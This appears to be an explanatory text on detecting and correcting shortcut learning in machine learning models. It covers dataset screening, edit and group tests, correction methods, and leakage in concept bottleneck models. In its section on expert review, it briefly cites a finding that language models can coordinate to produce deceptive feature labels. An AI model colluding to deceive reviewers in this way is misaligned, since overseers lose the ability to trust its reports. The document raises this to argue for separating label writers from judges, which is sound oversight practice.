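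Judging whether a feature is plausible requires knowledge of both the subject and how people collected the data. A dermatologist can say whether a dark border suggests melanoma but may not know that one clinic's camera produces wider images, while a technician or data manager may. Haufe and colleagues recommend that interdisciplinary panels decide what an explanation has to establish. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that developers and intended users, whose interests differ, should both help define the tests a model must pass.

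Experts also defer to machines. Haufe and colleagues cite research in which people accepted an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. They warn that people may adjust their beliefs to fit a wrong explanation and then find it plausible. It therefore helps if reviewers write down which features they expect a sound model to use before they see the explanation. Knowing the suspected fault helps even more, as it did for the warned participants in the dog-breed study and the researchers who rejected 55 features in the SHIFT experiment, but reviewers don't have this advantage when the fault is unknown.

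Language models can read far more features than people can, but in the automated version of SHIFT they agreed only moderately with people, even on gender and profession. They could well agree less on whether a scanner artefact is relevant to a diagnosis. Kim and colleagues mention a finding that language models can coordinate to produce deceptive feature labels, which is a reason not to let the same model write and judge the labels. A language model is better suited to sorting features for human review than to approving them. For borderline features, Kim and colleagues suggest consulting more experts and recording decisions in a shared codebook, so that similar features receive the same verdict.

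### Screening the dataset first

A reviewer can also find suspect features in the data before anyone trains a model. Drenkow and colleagues developed G-AUDIT for this purpose. For each attribute A recorded alongside the data, such as age, clinic or year, it computes two quantities.

- **Utility** is the information that the attribute gives about the label Y, measured as H(Y) − H(Y|A). Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label and H(Y|A) is what remains once the attribute is known.
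- **Detectability** is how well a network can recover the attribute from the input itself. The researchers train the network on part of the data and test it on the rest, in rotation, so that every example counts.

An attribute can become a shortcut only if it helps predict the label and a model can detect it in the input. When the label affects the input, as a disease affects an X-ray, a network might predict the attribute just by recognising the disease. To prevent this, G-AUDIT trains separate networks on the sick and the healthy patients.

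The table shows the results for a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, from which the researchers excluded any with missing attribute values. The label was "malignant" or "benign".

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
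| sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The most suspect features are properties that few people would think to check, such as image size, which probably stands in for the camera or the clinic. Even after the researchers resized every photograph to the same dimensions, a network could still recover the original height and width.

Utility values are hard to interpret by themselves, so Drenkow and colleagues estimate the possible damage with an artificial shortcut. They add an obvious mark to the images, link it to the label about as strongly as the real attribute is, and train a model. Then they test the model on images in which the mark always contradicts the label. For the three top attributes, the AUC fell by about 0.2 in this worst case. The real loss should be smaller, because image height is harder to detect than an obvious mark. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced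 the same two measures, checked them against hundreds of trained models and reliably identified nearly imperceptible artefacts.

Drenkow and colleagues state that experts still have to decide which of the screen's high-scoring attributes are reasonable. In the X-ray example, the hospital tag has a utility of 0.71 bits and the sign of disease 0.53 bits, and both are easy to detect, so the results don't show which one is implausible. The screen also covers only recorded attributes, and because it scores them one at a time, it would miss the combination of tag and ward described above. A high score shows that a model could use an attribute, but further testing is needed to find out whether a particular model does.

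### How many false alarms to expect

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 features, 10 of which are faulty, and has a 5% chance of misjudging each one. On average, the reviewer flags 9.5 of the faulty features and 49.5 of the 990 sound ones. Only 16% of the 59 flagged features are faulty, although the reviewer is right 95% of the time. The table shows how this changes under other assumptions.

| Review | Faults flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
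|---|---|---|---|
| one reviewer, 5% errors | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| one reviewer, 20% errors | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| two reviewers who must agree, 5% errors each | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| one reviewer, 5% errors, after a screen that leaves 100 features, 9 of them faulty | 8.6 | 4.6 | 65% |

An error rate of 5% is optimistic, given how much the *DECODE* researchers' decisions differed from the reference labels. The third row also assumes that the two reviewers err independently. Two doctors who have never heard of suppressor variables will both reject the negative weight on age, so a second reviewer with different training helps more than one with the same training.

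Screening helps by removing sound features before anyone can misjudge them, though in the last row it also discards one real fault. It saves time too. The *DECODE* researchers took a little under a minute to judge whether a feature's explanations fitted, so 1,000 features would take 12 to 16 hours at that pace.

Testing the 59 flagged features one by one will clear those that the model ignores, but not the suppressors, since the model does rely on them. Reviewers should still flag a feature when in doubt, because a wrongly flagged feature leads to one more test, while a wrongly approved one will probably never be tested.

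## Confirming the reliance and correcting it

Each feature that a reviewer flags is a hypothesis about the model, and there are three ways to test it.

| Test | What the tester needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the feature in the input | a way to change it and nothing else | the edit changes something else, or the input looks unnatural to the model |
| Compare groups | examples in which the feature and the label disagree | the data contain too few of them, or the groups differ in other ways |
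| Ablate the feature inside the model | the model's weights, and a unit or direction for the feature | useful information disappears with it, or other units carry the same information |

### Editing the input

Editing the input matches the definition of reliance most closely, and it works even when the tester can only query the model. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons had a watermark in Chinese characters. When they laid a similar transparent watermark over every validation image, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%.

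The drop in accuracy alone would be weak evidence, because a watermark across the middle of a picture covers part of the object. The carton predictions are stronger evidence. With the watermark, the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to 7.6%, and its accuracy on real cartons rose by 40 percentage points. One version of CLIP lost 4.4 points of accuracy, but its average carton probability barely moved, so most of that loss probably had another cause. It still recognised real cartons 12 points more often with the watermark, so it did use the watermark when a carton was a likely answer.

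Any large edit can move a model's score, so *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) recommends comparing each edit with a placebo edit. This is an irrelevant edit of the same kind, such as replacing a background with another of the same type.

Images are easiest to edit cleanly when the tester has them in layers. Li and colleagues built a dataset called UrbanCars by pasting a car and a second object, such as a fireplug or a cow, onto a street or country background. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes a test that replaces only the background layer, without the image generator that an ordinary photograph would need to fill in what was behind the car. Delzer and Bender warn that networks behave unpredictably on images unlike their training data, so a changed output may be caused by the editing itself.

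Adding a cue can be a cleaner test of reliance than removing one. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes an agent that learned to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical questions by running code. In training, a pair of formatting tags accompanied the factual questions. Adding these tags to a mathematical question made the agent search the web, although the question had not changed.

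### Comparing groups

When testers cannot edit a feature cleanly, existing data may already contain the examples they need for the comparison. They group the examples by label and suspected feature, then compute the accuracy in each group. The X-ray classifier that follows the hospital tag has an overall accuracy of 95%, but it is right about everyone in two of the four groups and wrong about everyone in the other two. Its average accuracy over the groups is therefore 50%, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

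Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues used this approach on a large scale in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026. They examined pathology models that estimate from a microscope image whether a tumour has a particular mutation or other molecular marker, which normally takes a laboratory test. According to the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers.

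The markers often occur together. For example, mutations in the BRAF gene often accompany microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair, so a model can predict BRAF by recognising MSI. Accuracy fell substantially when the researchers tested models only on patients who shared a related factor, such as MSI or high-grade breast cancer. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions* reports that performance often depended on related markers, tumour grade or the total number of mutations.

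A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have MSI, and 100 of them have the BRAF mutation, compared with 40 of the other 800. A model that detects only MSI gives a high score to 100 of the 140 patients with the mutation and 100 of the 860 without it, so its AUC is 0.80. Among patients with MSI, it gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is 0.50.

The fall in accuracy is good evidence that the models' overall scores depended heavily on related factors, but it does not identify the visual feature involved. Part of the fall could also come from the subgroups being harder to classify, since high-grade tumours may resemble one another more than tumours in general. Comparing the models with a simple baseline avoids that problem. For some markers, the models scored just over 80%, while predictions from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already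 record, scored about 75%.

Group comparison fails when a group is nearly empty, as tends to happen with the strongest shortcuts. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the smallest groups had only two validation images, so accuracy in those groups could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. One of their networks, trained to detect breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals, scored 99% across all the validation images but only 9.2% in its worst group on a large test set.

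Each group needs examples the network was not trained on. The same network classified every training image correctly in all four groups because it had memorised the few exceptions. If no such examples exist, someone has to collect them or create them by editing images.

### Ablating the feature inside the model

Ablation suits features that no simple edit can isolate, such as the gender features removed in the SHIFT experiment. But the result can also reflect other features whose directions overlap with the one removed. Suppose the directions for the hospital tag and the sign of disease have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Removing the tag's direction then removes 0.6² = 36% of the signal along the sign's direction, so the output would change even if the model ignored the tag. Ablating a random direction with similar activity gives some idea of how much removing any direction changes the output.

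An unchanged output is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same information. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts affect many layers in different ways. Shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, while deep layers mostly lost the features needed for the task. Ablating a shortcut in a deep layer cannot restore those lost features.

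### UNMASK, an automated test for text classifiers

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) combined group comparison with input edits in a procedure that needs no human labels beyond those in the training data. They applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, trained on the MNLI dataset. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it or does neither.

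1. **Propose features.** A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the second sentence contains *never*", so that a computer can check the pattern on every example.
2. **Keep those that predict a label.** A statistical test, corrected for the number of patterns, selects the ones associated with a label. They must pass again on data held back for this purpose.
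3. **Screen on counter-evidence.** The procedure takes examples that have the pattern but not the label it usually predicts, and checks whether the classifier still outputs that label unusually often.
4. **Verify by editing.** GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the relation between the sentences. The program confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the relation is the same. Rejected rewrites go back with feedback for another attempt.

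Suppose the screening step examines the word "never", which tends to go with contradiction. Of 200 examples that contain it but are not contradictions, the classifier calls 60 contradictions. Of 1,000 control examples without the word, it calls 100 contradictions. The rates are 0.30 and 0.10, and the pooled rate is 160/1,200 = 0.133. The two-proportion test divides the difference by its standard error:

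z = (0.30 − 0.10) / √[0.133 × 0.867 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)] = 0.20 / 0.0263 ≈ 7.6

A z above 1.64 passes a one-sided test at the 5% level, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The controls should not be contradictions either, because correct answers would then raise their rate and hide the effect.

The excess may still have another cause. Sentences with "never" might be longer or more confusing, which is why the editing step follows. It computes

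Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

for each pair. Ravuru and Srivastava count the classifier as relying on the pattern if the average Δp is significantly negative and exceeds a minimum size, which was 0.03.

The screening step uses the training data, which may be adequate for a collection as large as MNLI. Fresh data are safer, because screening on training data would have missed the fault in the breast cancer network, which made no mistakes on its training images.

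The procedure selected ten patterns from MNLI, including negation, sentence length and three kinds of word overlap between the sentences. Most were biases that earlier researchers had found by hand. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. A pattern's strength in the data poorly predicted whether a model used it. One combination, "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its label by ten, but by this test neither model relied on it.

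On film reviews, the edits did not confirm reliance on any of the 13 sentiment words tested in two datasets. A sentiment classifier probably does use such words, but an edit that keeps a review positive leaves other positive words in place, so the output barely changes. The test measures whether a pattern matters when the meaning stays the same, so it is suited to detecting shortcuts but can miss other features the model uses.

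Errors in the edits limit how small an effect the test can establish. Human reviewers found that 94 of 100 accepted rewrites had kept the correct label. If the other six each lowered the probability from near 1 to near 0, they alone would produce an average Δp of −0.06, twice the threshold. When several patterns occur in the same text, the procedure removes them together, so the measured shift reflects their combined effect. The test does not cover shortcuts that no short program can express, such as topic or style.

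### Correcting the model

Once a test confirms the reliance, developers can remove the feature, rebalance the data or penalise the model for using the feature.

**Removal** can take place in the input, by cropping a tag out of every X-ray, or inside the network. A method called P-ClArC finds a direction v for the feature, as in TCAV, and replaces the activity a with

a′ = a − v(v · a) + v(v · z)

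where z is the average activity on examples without the feature and v has length 1. Every input then looks equally untagged to the later layers. The risk is the loss of useful information described above, which Pahde and colleagues call collateral damage. Ravuru and Srivastava saw a severe case when they erased the confirmed patterns from BERT with a similar method, LEACE, and accuracy on MNLI fell by about 15 points. A variant of P-ClArC reduces the damage by changing only the inputs that appear to contain the feature.

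**Rebalancing** gives more influence to the examples that contradict the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of examples from each group. Group DRO trains the whole network and gives more weight to groups with large errors. Developers can also add examples with counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which edits each image until the faulty model changes its answer. A teacher then judges whether the class has really changed. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

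**Penalties** add a term to the training loss. Right for the Right Reasons penalises gradients on pixels that someone has marked as irrelevant. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the feature's direction inside the network:

loss = prediction error + λ(∇f(a) · v)²

In the X-ray classifier, a tag weight of 3 would cost 9λ, and halving the weight would cut the cost to a quarter.

Delzer and Bender compared five of these methods on small datasets with very strong shortcuts. All but CFKD need to know which group each image belongs to, so the researchers ran those four once with the true groups and once with groups inferred by Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heat maps. The inferred groups were usable on five of the nine datasets. The table averages the worst-group accuracy over those five.

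| Method | True groups | Inferred groups |
|---|---|---|
| none | 22% | 22% |
| DFR | 44% | 39% |
| Group DRO | 51% | 49% |
| P-ClArC | 52% | 41% |
| RR-ClArC | 58% | 48% |
| CFKD (no groups needed) | 64% | 64% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets and the second highest on two others. It was also the only method that helped much when the shortcut was as complex as a person's gender. But the teacher in these trials was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. A real expert would have had to judge about 4,000 edited images per dataset and might make more mistakes. DFR was at a disadvantage because it reused training images that the network had already memorised, whereas its inventors recommend fresh ones.

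The averages also hide failures. On one version of the breast cancer data, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%. With inferred groups, every other method except DFR lowered it too. The researchers chose settings by validation accuracy, which depended on two images in the smallest groups, so some of the differences between methods are probably due to luck.

With more data, simple rebalancing can be enough. Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed patterns as groups for DFR on about 269,000 online comments labelled as toxic or not. BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above an earlier result of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. On MNLI, DFR did not help, and methods that train the model alongside a deliberately biased one did best. The benefit of correction also depends on the strength of the shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement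 in Medical Imaging* (2026), corrections on artificial digit images helped little until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of cases. At 95%, most methods raised the AUC by about 0.05 to 0.10.

Adding edited images brings a further risk, because an edit may alter the real evidence while the image keeps its old label. For a simplified linear model, Alavi derived the largest share of such errors that still leaves every group correctly classified. With one shortcut left uncorrected, it is

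δ* = (p − ρ) / (2p − 1)

where p is how often the real sign agrees with the label and ρ is how often the shortcut does. If p = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8, training tolerates 12.5% bad edits. If the remaining shortcut is the hospital tag, with ρ = 0.95, the result is negative, and even perfect edits of other features cannot rescue the worst group.

### A complete cycle on medical data

Reveal2Revise arranges these steps in a cycle of finding a shortcut, modelling it, correcting the network and testing again. Pahde and colleagues applied it to photographs of skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and heart recordings. Some shortcuts were already in the data, such as rulers beside malignant lesions. The researchers added others, including a dark circle like the edge of a microscope's view.

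The researchers clustered explanations of the network's predictions to find its shortcuts. Clustering heat maps of skin lesions separated the images with the dark circle, which always lies in the same place. The images with rulers were scattered across the plot and formed a cluster only when the researchers used relevance scores from inside the network. No method found every shortcut. A shortcut that dominates a class may not stand out as unusual.

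The researchers fitted a direction for the shortcut from a few confirmed examples and ranked all the images along it. A person checked the high-ranking images that had no label for the shortcut, corrected the labels and fitted the direction again. This process found rulers and pacemakers missing from the existing labels, and it means experts don't have to search the whole dataset.

Pahde and colleagues then corrected the networks by penalties and by removal. To test the result, they inserted the artefact into test images of every class, so that it no longer predicted the class, and compared accuracy with and without it. All the methods improved accuracy on the altered images, and the researchers report that accuracy stayed high on the clean ones.

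They also measured how much attribution fell on the artefact and how far the TCAV score was from 0.5, the value that indicates no consistent effect. The TCAV score is a weak check on RR-ClArC because both use the gradient along the shortcut's direction. If that direction is slightly wrong, training can bring the score to 0.5 while the network still uses the shortcut. Accuracy on edited inputs does not have this problem, so it should be the deciding test of whether the correction worked.

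### Why the check has to start again

Correcting one shortcut changes the model, and its remaining shortcuts may then do more harm than before. Li and colleagues tested this on UrbanCars, where the background and a second object each matched the type of car in 95% of training images. They measured how much accuracy fell when only the background was unusual, only the object was, or both were. Many methods that reduced reliance on one shortcut increased reliance on the other, including methods designed to combat shortcuts.

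Their watermark results contain a possible example from ordinary photographs. One ResNet-50 was trained on images with altered textures to discourage reliance on texture. Adding the watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 percentage points, versus 40 for the standard version. But its overall accuracy fell less than the standard version's, so the evidence that it relied more on the watermark is mixed.

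Alavi's linear model shows how a correction can hurt some groups even if reliance on the other shortcut stays the same. Suppose the sign of disease adds 2 to a classifier's score for the right answer. The tag adds 3 if it agrees with the right answer and subtracts 3 if it disagrees, and image brightness adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way. The classifier is right when the total is positive.

| Images | Before | Brightness corrected | Both corrected |
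|---|---|---|---|
| both shortcuts agree | 7.5 | 5 | 2 |
| only brightness misleads | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
| only the tag misleads | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| both mislead | −3.5 | −1 | 2 |

When a developer corrects for brightness, the model starts to misclassify the images in the third row, because brightness had been cancelling out the misleading tag, which still has a weight of 3. The worst total improves from −3.5 to −1, and Alavi proved that in this model correcting more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy. A developer who tracked only worst-group accuracy would therefore miss the harm to patients in the third row. Experiments with deep networks on synthetic and real images showed the same pattern.

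In real data, removing one shortcut can also increase the model's weight on the one that remains. The shortcuts in Alavi's model are independent once the label is known, but in real data a tag and a scanner's brightness may both come from the same hospital. A model retrained without one can then rely more on the other, as when a pneumonia model is retrained without its asthma input and relies on wheezing instead.

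Alavi's procedure, PEEL, repeats the test and the correction until no candidate edit moves the model's score more than a placebo edit does. Tracking the score is safer than tracking only the final answer, because a tester who edits one feature at a time could see no change in the answer and stop too early. For example, if the sign contributes 2 to the score and two shortcuts contribute 1.5 each, reversing either shortcut leaves the answer right (2 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 2), but reversing both makes it wrong (2 − 3 = −1).

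When PEEL chose from exact edits supplied with the datasets, it did better on UrbanCars than methods that need group labels. With edits from an image generator, it beat ordinary training on five of six benchmarks but did worse than with exact edits. The stopping rule covers only proposed edits, so each round should also search the corrected model for features again.

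## What a clean result means when part of the model stays opaque

When an inspection finds nothing suspicious, the model may still rely on something in a part that nobody could read. Researchers can still test a feature they already suspect. For example, editing the hospital tag on an X-ray shows how the tag affects the diagnosis, whatever route the information takes through the network. But the unread parts make it much harder to discover features that nobody suspects. How much to trust a clean result therefore depends on what information could pass through those parts.

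### Below the named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, an ordinary deep network predicts the concepts, so sensible weights on "wing pattern" and "leg color" don't establish that the model identifies birds sensibly. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, drew heat maps for individual concepts, using the same bird photographs as Koh and colleagues. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. For "leg color", none of the attribution methods they tried highlighted the leg. Training the concept predictor separately from the label predictor made no difference.

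A likely explanation is that all training photographs of a species in this dataset are labelled with the same concept values, so a network that recognises the species from its beak can give the right wing pattern without using the wing. The fault would show only on an unusual bird, such as a young one whose plumage differs from the adult's.

Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing heat-map methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, so their maps are only moderate evidence. Editing the photograph would give stronger evidence. If recolouring the legs leaves the value of "leg color" unchanged but recolouring the beak changes it, the concept has the wrong name.

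*Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It attributes concept predictors' use of the wrong parts of the input to inaccurate concept labels and unclear links between concepts and inputs. On artificial and real images, it shows that the predictors can learn to use the right parts if the concepts do not always occur together. A developer can check this before training by counting, for each pair of concepts, how many examples have one without the other.

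### Inside the concept values

Most models represent a concept as a number between 0 and 1. Even when the concept predictor responds to the right thing, that number can carry information beyond the concept, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model's only concept is the sign of disease from the earlier X-ray example, and it predicts these values.

| Sign | Tag | Value of the concept | Rounded value |
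|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0.05 | 0 |
| absent | present | 0.15 | 0 |
| present | absent | 0.85 | 1 |
| present | present | 0.95 | 1 |

A label predictor that outputs "sick" for values between 0.1 and 0.5 or above 0.9 follows the hospital tag exactly. A reviewer would still find the concept perfectly accurate, because the rounded values are right in every row.

Leakage can occur even if the concept predictor is trained without the task labels. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed all fours and fives from the data, so both concepts were false for every image and their true values could give no better than 50% accuracy. They trained the concept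 predictor first and fixed it, then trained a second network to do the task from the two predicted probabilities, and it reached 69% accuracy.

The probability for "is a four" could help predict whether a digit is odd or even because it depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between fours and other digits. A nine probably gets a higher value than a zero. The two probabilities tracked the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Someone who saw that "is a four" helped to predict the label would have drawn a false conclusion about fours.

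Joint training makes the problem worse. In another experiment, the label was positive if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had only two of the concepts. Knowing whether those two are true allows an AUC of at most 0.875, because when exactly one is true, the label is equally likely to be positive or negative. The jointly trained model scored 0.999, so its values for those two concepts must also have carried information about the third.

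Margeloiu and colleagues found the same pattern in knee X-rays. They trained models that each used a single concept and compared them with a predictor that received the radiologists' true value for that concept. The typical error in the arthritis grade was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true values, but only 0.44 to 0.50 with the jointly trained models. Models whose two parts were trained separately had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, much closer to the error achievable from the concept alone.

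These comparisons suggest a simple measure, which Kalampalikis and colleagues write as

leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

They applied it to pictures of clothing with eight broad concepts. T-shirts, pullovers and shirts all count as "tops", so a model using only the true concepts can reach at most 60.0% accuracy. An ordinary concept bottleneck reached 91.2%, a leakage of 31.2 percentage points. When they replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, accuracy fell to about 60%.

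A measured leakage of zero is weaker evidence than it seems. Adding concepts for the seasons raised the accuracy achievable from the true concepts to 100%, which no model can exceed, however much its concept values leak. The calculation also requires the best possible predictor, but Kalampalikis and colleagues used linear predictors, which can underestimate that accuracy and so overstate leakage.

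CREAM, a design by Kalampalikis and colleagues, is one of several remedies that reduce leakage. It fixes in advance which concepts may affect which labels. Without a side channel, it scored 57.1% on the clothing task, so its measured leakage was zero. Restricting the links from concepts to labels was enough to eliminate the measured leakage. Restricting only the links between concepts left 30.3 points of leakage, or 7.6 if the model also treated some concepts as mutually exclusive.

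Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 would stop the tag from leaking in the table above. Rounding is less reliable with many concepts, because a long list of yes-or-no answers can also describe an image in detail. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect. They also tried adding a spare unit for the missing concept, but it did not reliably learn it, and the named values still leaked. Making the concepts uncorrelated also failed to stop the leakage, since uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

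A more recent design, the "minimal" bottleneck in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), constrains the concept's internal representation. An ordinary bottleneck learns to predict the concept from this representation, and the minimal version also learns to predict the representation from the concept. Any information beyond the concept, such as a trace of the tag, makes this second prediction harder, so training should discourage it.

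### Beside the concepts

A side channel, which lets information reach the label without passing through the concepts, makes up for an incomplete list of concepts, but a hospital tag can use it too. Debot and Marra measure how much a model depends on this path by running it in two modes. In default mode, the model predicts as usual. In bottleneck mode, they replace the side channel's output with something that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is

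SIS = inputs with the same prediction in both modes / all inputs

so a score of 100% means that disabling the side channel never changed a prediction.

Debot and Marra tested several designs on two tasks: judging attributes such as "young" in photographs of celebrities, and adding two handwritten digits. In the second task, the concepts were the digits, which fully determine the sum. Models trained only for accuracy still scored low, including flexible ones that could have computed the sum from the concepts. The training loss is the same whichever route produces the right answer, so training doesn't favour the readable one.

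A linear last layer can also make a model rely on the side channel. Such a model can compute "exactly one of these two concepts is present" only if the side channel supplies one unit for "the first but not the second" and another for the reverse. The reviewer then sees only two unnamed units, even though their information comes from the concepts.

To discourage this, Debot and Marra add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the predictions in the two modes. The resulting drop in accuracy depends on the model and the task. A model with a linear last layer that judged celebrity photographs was 84.75% accurate with the penalty and 84.94% without it. The penalty also shifted the model's largest weights for "young", many of which had belonged to unnamed units, to concepts such as grey hair. On the addition task, flexible models stayed accurate without the side channel, but linear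 ones were readable only when they were very inaccurate.

The SIS can be high even when the side channel determines every prediction. Suppose the earlier X-ray classifier, which computes 2 × sign + 3 × tag − 2.5, has the sign as its only named concept and receives the tag through the side channel. In default mode, the diagnosis always follows the tag. Bottleneck mode replaces the tag with its average, which is 0.5 because half the patients have one. The classifier's output becomes 2 × sign − 1, so the diagnosis follows the sign. The sign and the tag agree for 86% of patients, so the SIS is 86%. If tags were assigned by coin flip, the SIS would be 50%.

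The other 14% of patients, who have either a tag or the sign but not both, are more informative than the score. A reviewer who looked through the X-rays on which the two modes disagree would have a fair chance of noticing this pattern, even without having suspected the tag beforehand.

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a different measure, Concept Channel Importance (CCI). They treat the concepts as one player and the side channel as another, and divide the model's performance between them with Shapley values:

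φ(concepts) = ½ [v(concepts) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(side channel)]

CCI = φ(concepts) / [φ(concepts) + φ(side channel)]

Here v is the model's performance when it has only the listed information, and φ(side channel) has the same form with the concepts and the side channel swapped. For the X-ray classifier, v measured by accuracy is 90% with only the sign, 95% with only the tag, 95% with both and 50% with neither. The concepts get 20 points and the side channel gets 25, so the CCI is 20/45 = 0.44.

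Kalampalikis and colleagues require a CCI above 0.5, so this classifier would fail. But if the tag matched the true label in 89% of images instead of 95%, the CCI would be 20/39 = 0.51 and the classifier would pass, although its diagnosis still followed the tag for every patient. It would pass because the Shapley value credits the concepts with what they could predict alone, even when they never change the output. A CCI slightly above 0.5 is therefore poor evidence that the side channel is harmless.

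CREAM controls the side channel by disabling it at random during training, with a probability p that the developer chooses. A higher p raised the CCI, which fell below 0.5 in models with almost no dropout. On the clothing data with incomplete concepts, accuracy stayed close to an ordinary network's even when p was near 1. As a developer would hope, the side channel's units also varied most for classes that the concepts cannot separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and hardly at all for trousers and dresses. In Debot and Marra's comparison, however, dropout improved the SIS less than their direct penalty did.

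### In the error of a sparse autoencoder

The error that a sparse autoencoder leaves is unreadable too. In the language model that Marks and colleagues used for the SHIFT experiment, this error accounted for only 1% to 15% of the variance in the activity. The features accounted for the rest of the variance, but they don't necessarily explain 85% to 99% of what the model does.

Marks and colleagues tested this on grammar, asking the model to choose the verb form that agrees with a subject, as in "the parents are". They selected a small circuit of features and error terms, set everything outside it to its average value, and computed

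faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

where m measures how strongly the model prefers the right verb and "nothing" means that every feature and error term is at its average. Fewer than 100 features and error terms recovered most of the performance. Then the researchers removed the errors from the residual stream, the main path that carries activity from layer to layer. This severely disrupted the model and lowered the best performance that any number of features could reach. Removing the errors from the other components did less damage.

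A small share of the variance can have a large effect on the output because later layers do not weight all activity equally. Suppose the activity has two parts that vary independently, with variances of 99 and 1, and the output is 0.1 times the first plus 3 times the second. The first part contributes 0.1² × 99 = 0.99 to the variance of the output, and the second contributes 3² × 1 = 9. If the autoencoder reproduced only the first part, it would explain 99% of the variance in the activity but only about 10% of the variance in the output.

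The disruption does not prove that the errors contained information about grammar, because later layers may work badly on activity unlike anything they received in training. In a second experiment, Marks and colleagues left all the errors in place but removed a few features from the circuit. The model could no longer do the task, so the errors alone were not enough to choose the right verb.

A clean result is reassuring for a behaviour that the features capture well, but autoencoders tend to miss rare shortcuts, and whatever they miss stays in the error term. Marks and colleagues treat each error term as a part of the model with its own measurable effect, and noticed that better autoencoders generally left a smaller share of the total effect in the errors. An inspector should report this share along with the variance. To test a suspected tag, the inspector could take an X-ray with and without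 it, swap only the error term between the two, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

### How many tests a clean result needs

Scores such as the SIS come from a sample of inputs, so they have a margin of error. Debot and Marra calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality,

P(|measured score − true score| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where n is the number of test inputs, drawn independently from the inputs the model will meet. Setting the right side to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence:

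ε = √[ln(40) / 2n]

For n = 1,000, the margin is √(3.69/2,000) = 0.043, so a measured score of 60% means a true score between about 55.7% and 64.3%. The range Debot and Marra give for this example, 58% to 62%, is too narrow. A margin of 2 points would need about 4,600 inputs. Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative margin, but even the usual normal approximation gives 3 points for 1,000 inputs.

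A narrow margin around an average says little about rare inputs. If a model uses its side channel to change the prediction on one input in 10,000, its true SIS is 99.99%. The chance that at least one such input appears among n random tests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Random tests | Chance of at least one such input |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A hospital group that ran the model on a million X-rays a year would encounter about 100 of these cases. The table also assumes the tester recognises the fault whenever it appears. If the tester notices only half of the cases, reaching 95% takes about 60,000 tests.

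If 1,000 random tests show no fault, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the fault affects fewer than about 3 inputs in 1,000. This is useful if the fault makes an estimate slightly worse, but much less useful if it causes the model to miss a cancer. To detect rarer faults with the same number of tests, the tester has to choose inputs that are more likely to trigger them, such as images from unusual scanners, but the result then no longer estimates how often the fault occurs in use.

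### Written reasoning as a readable part

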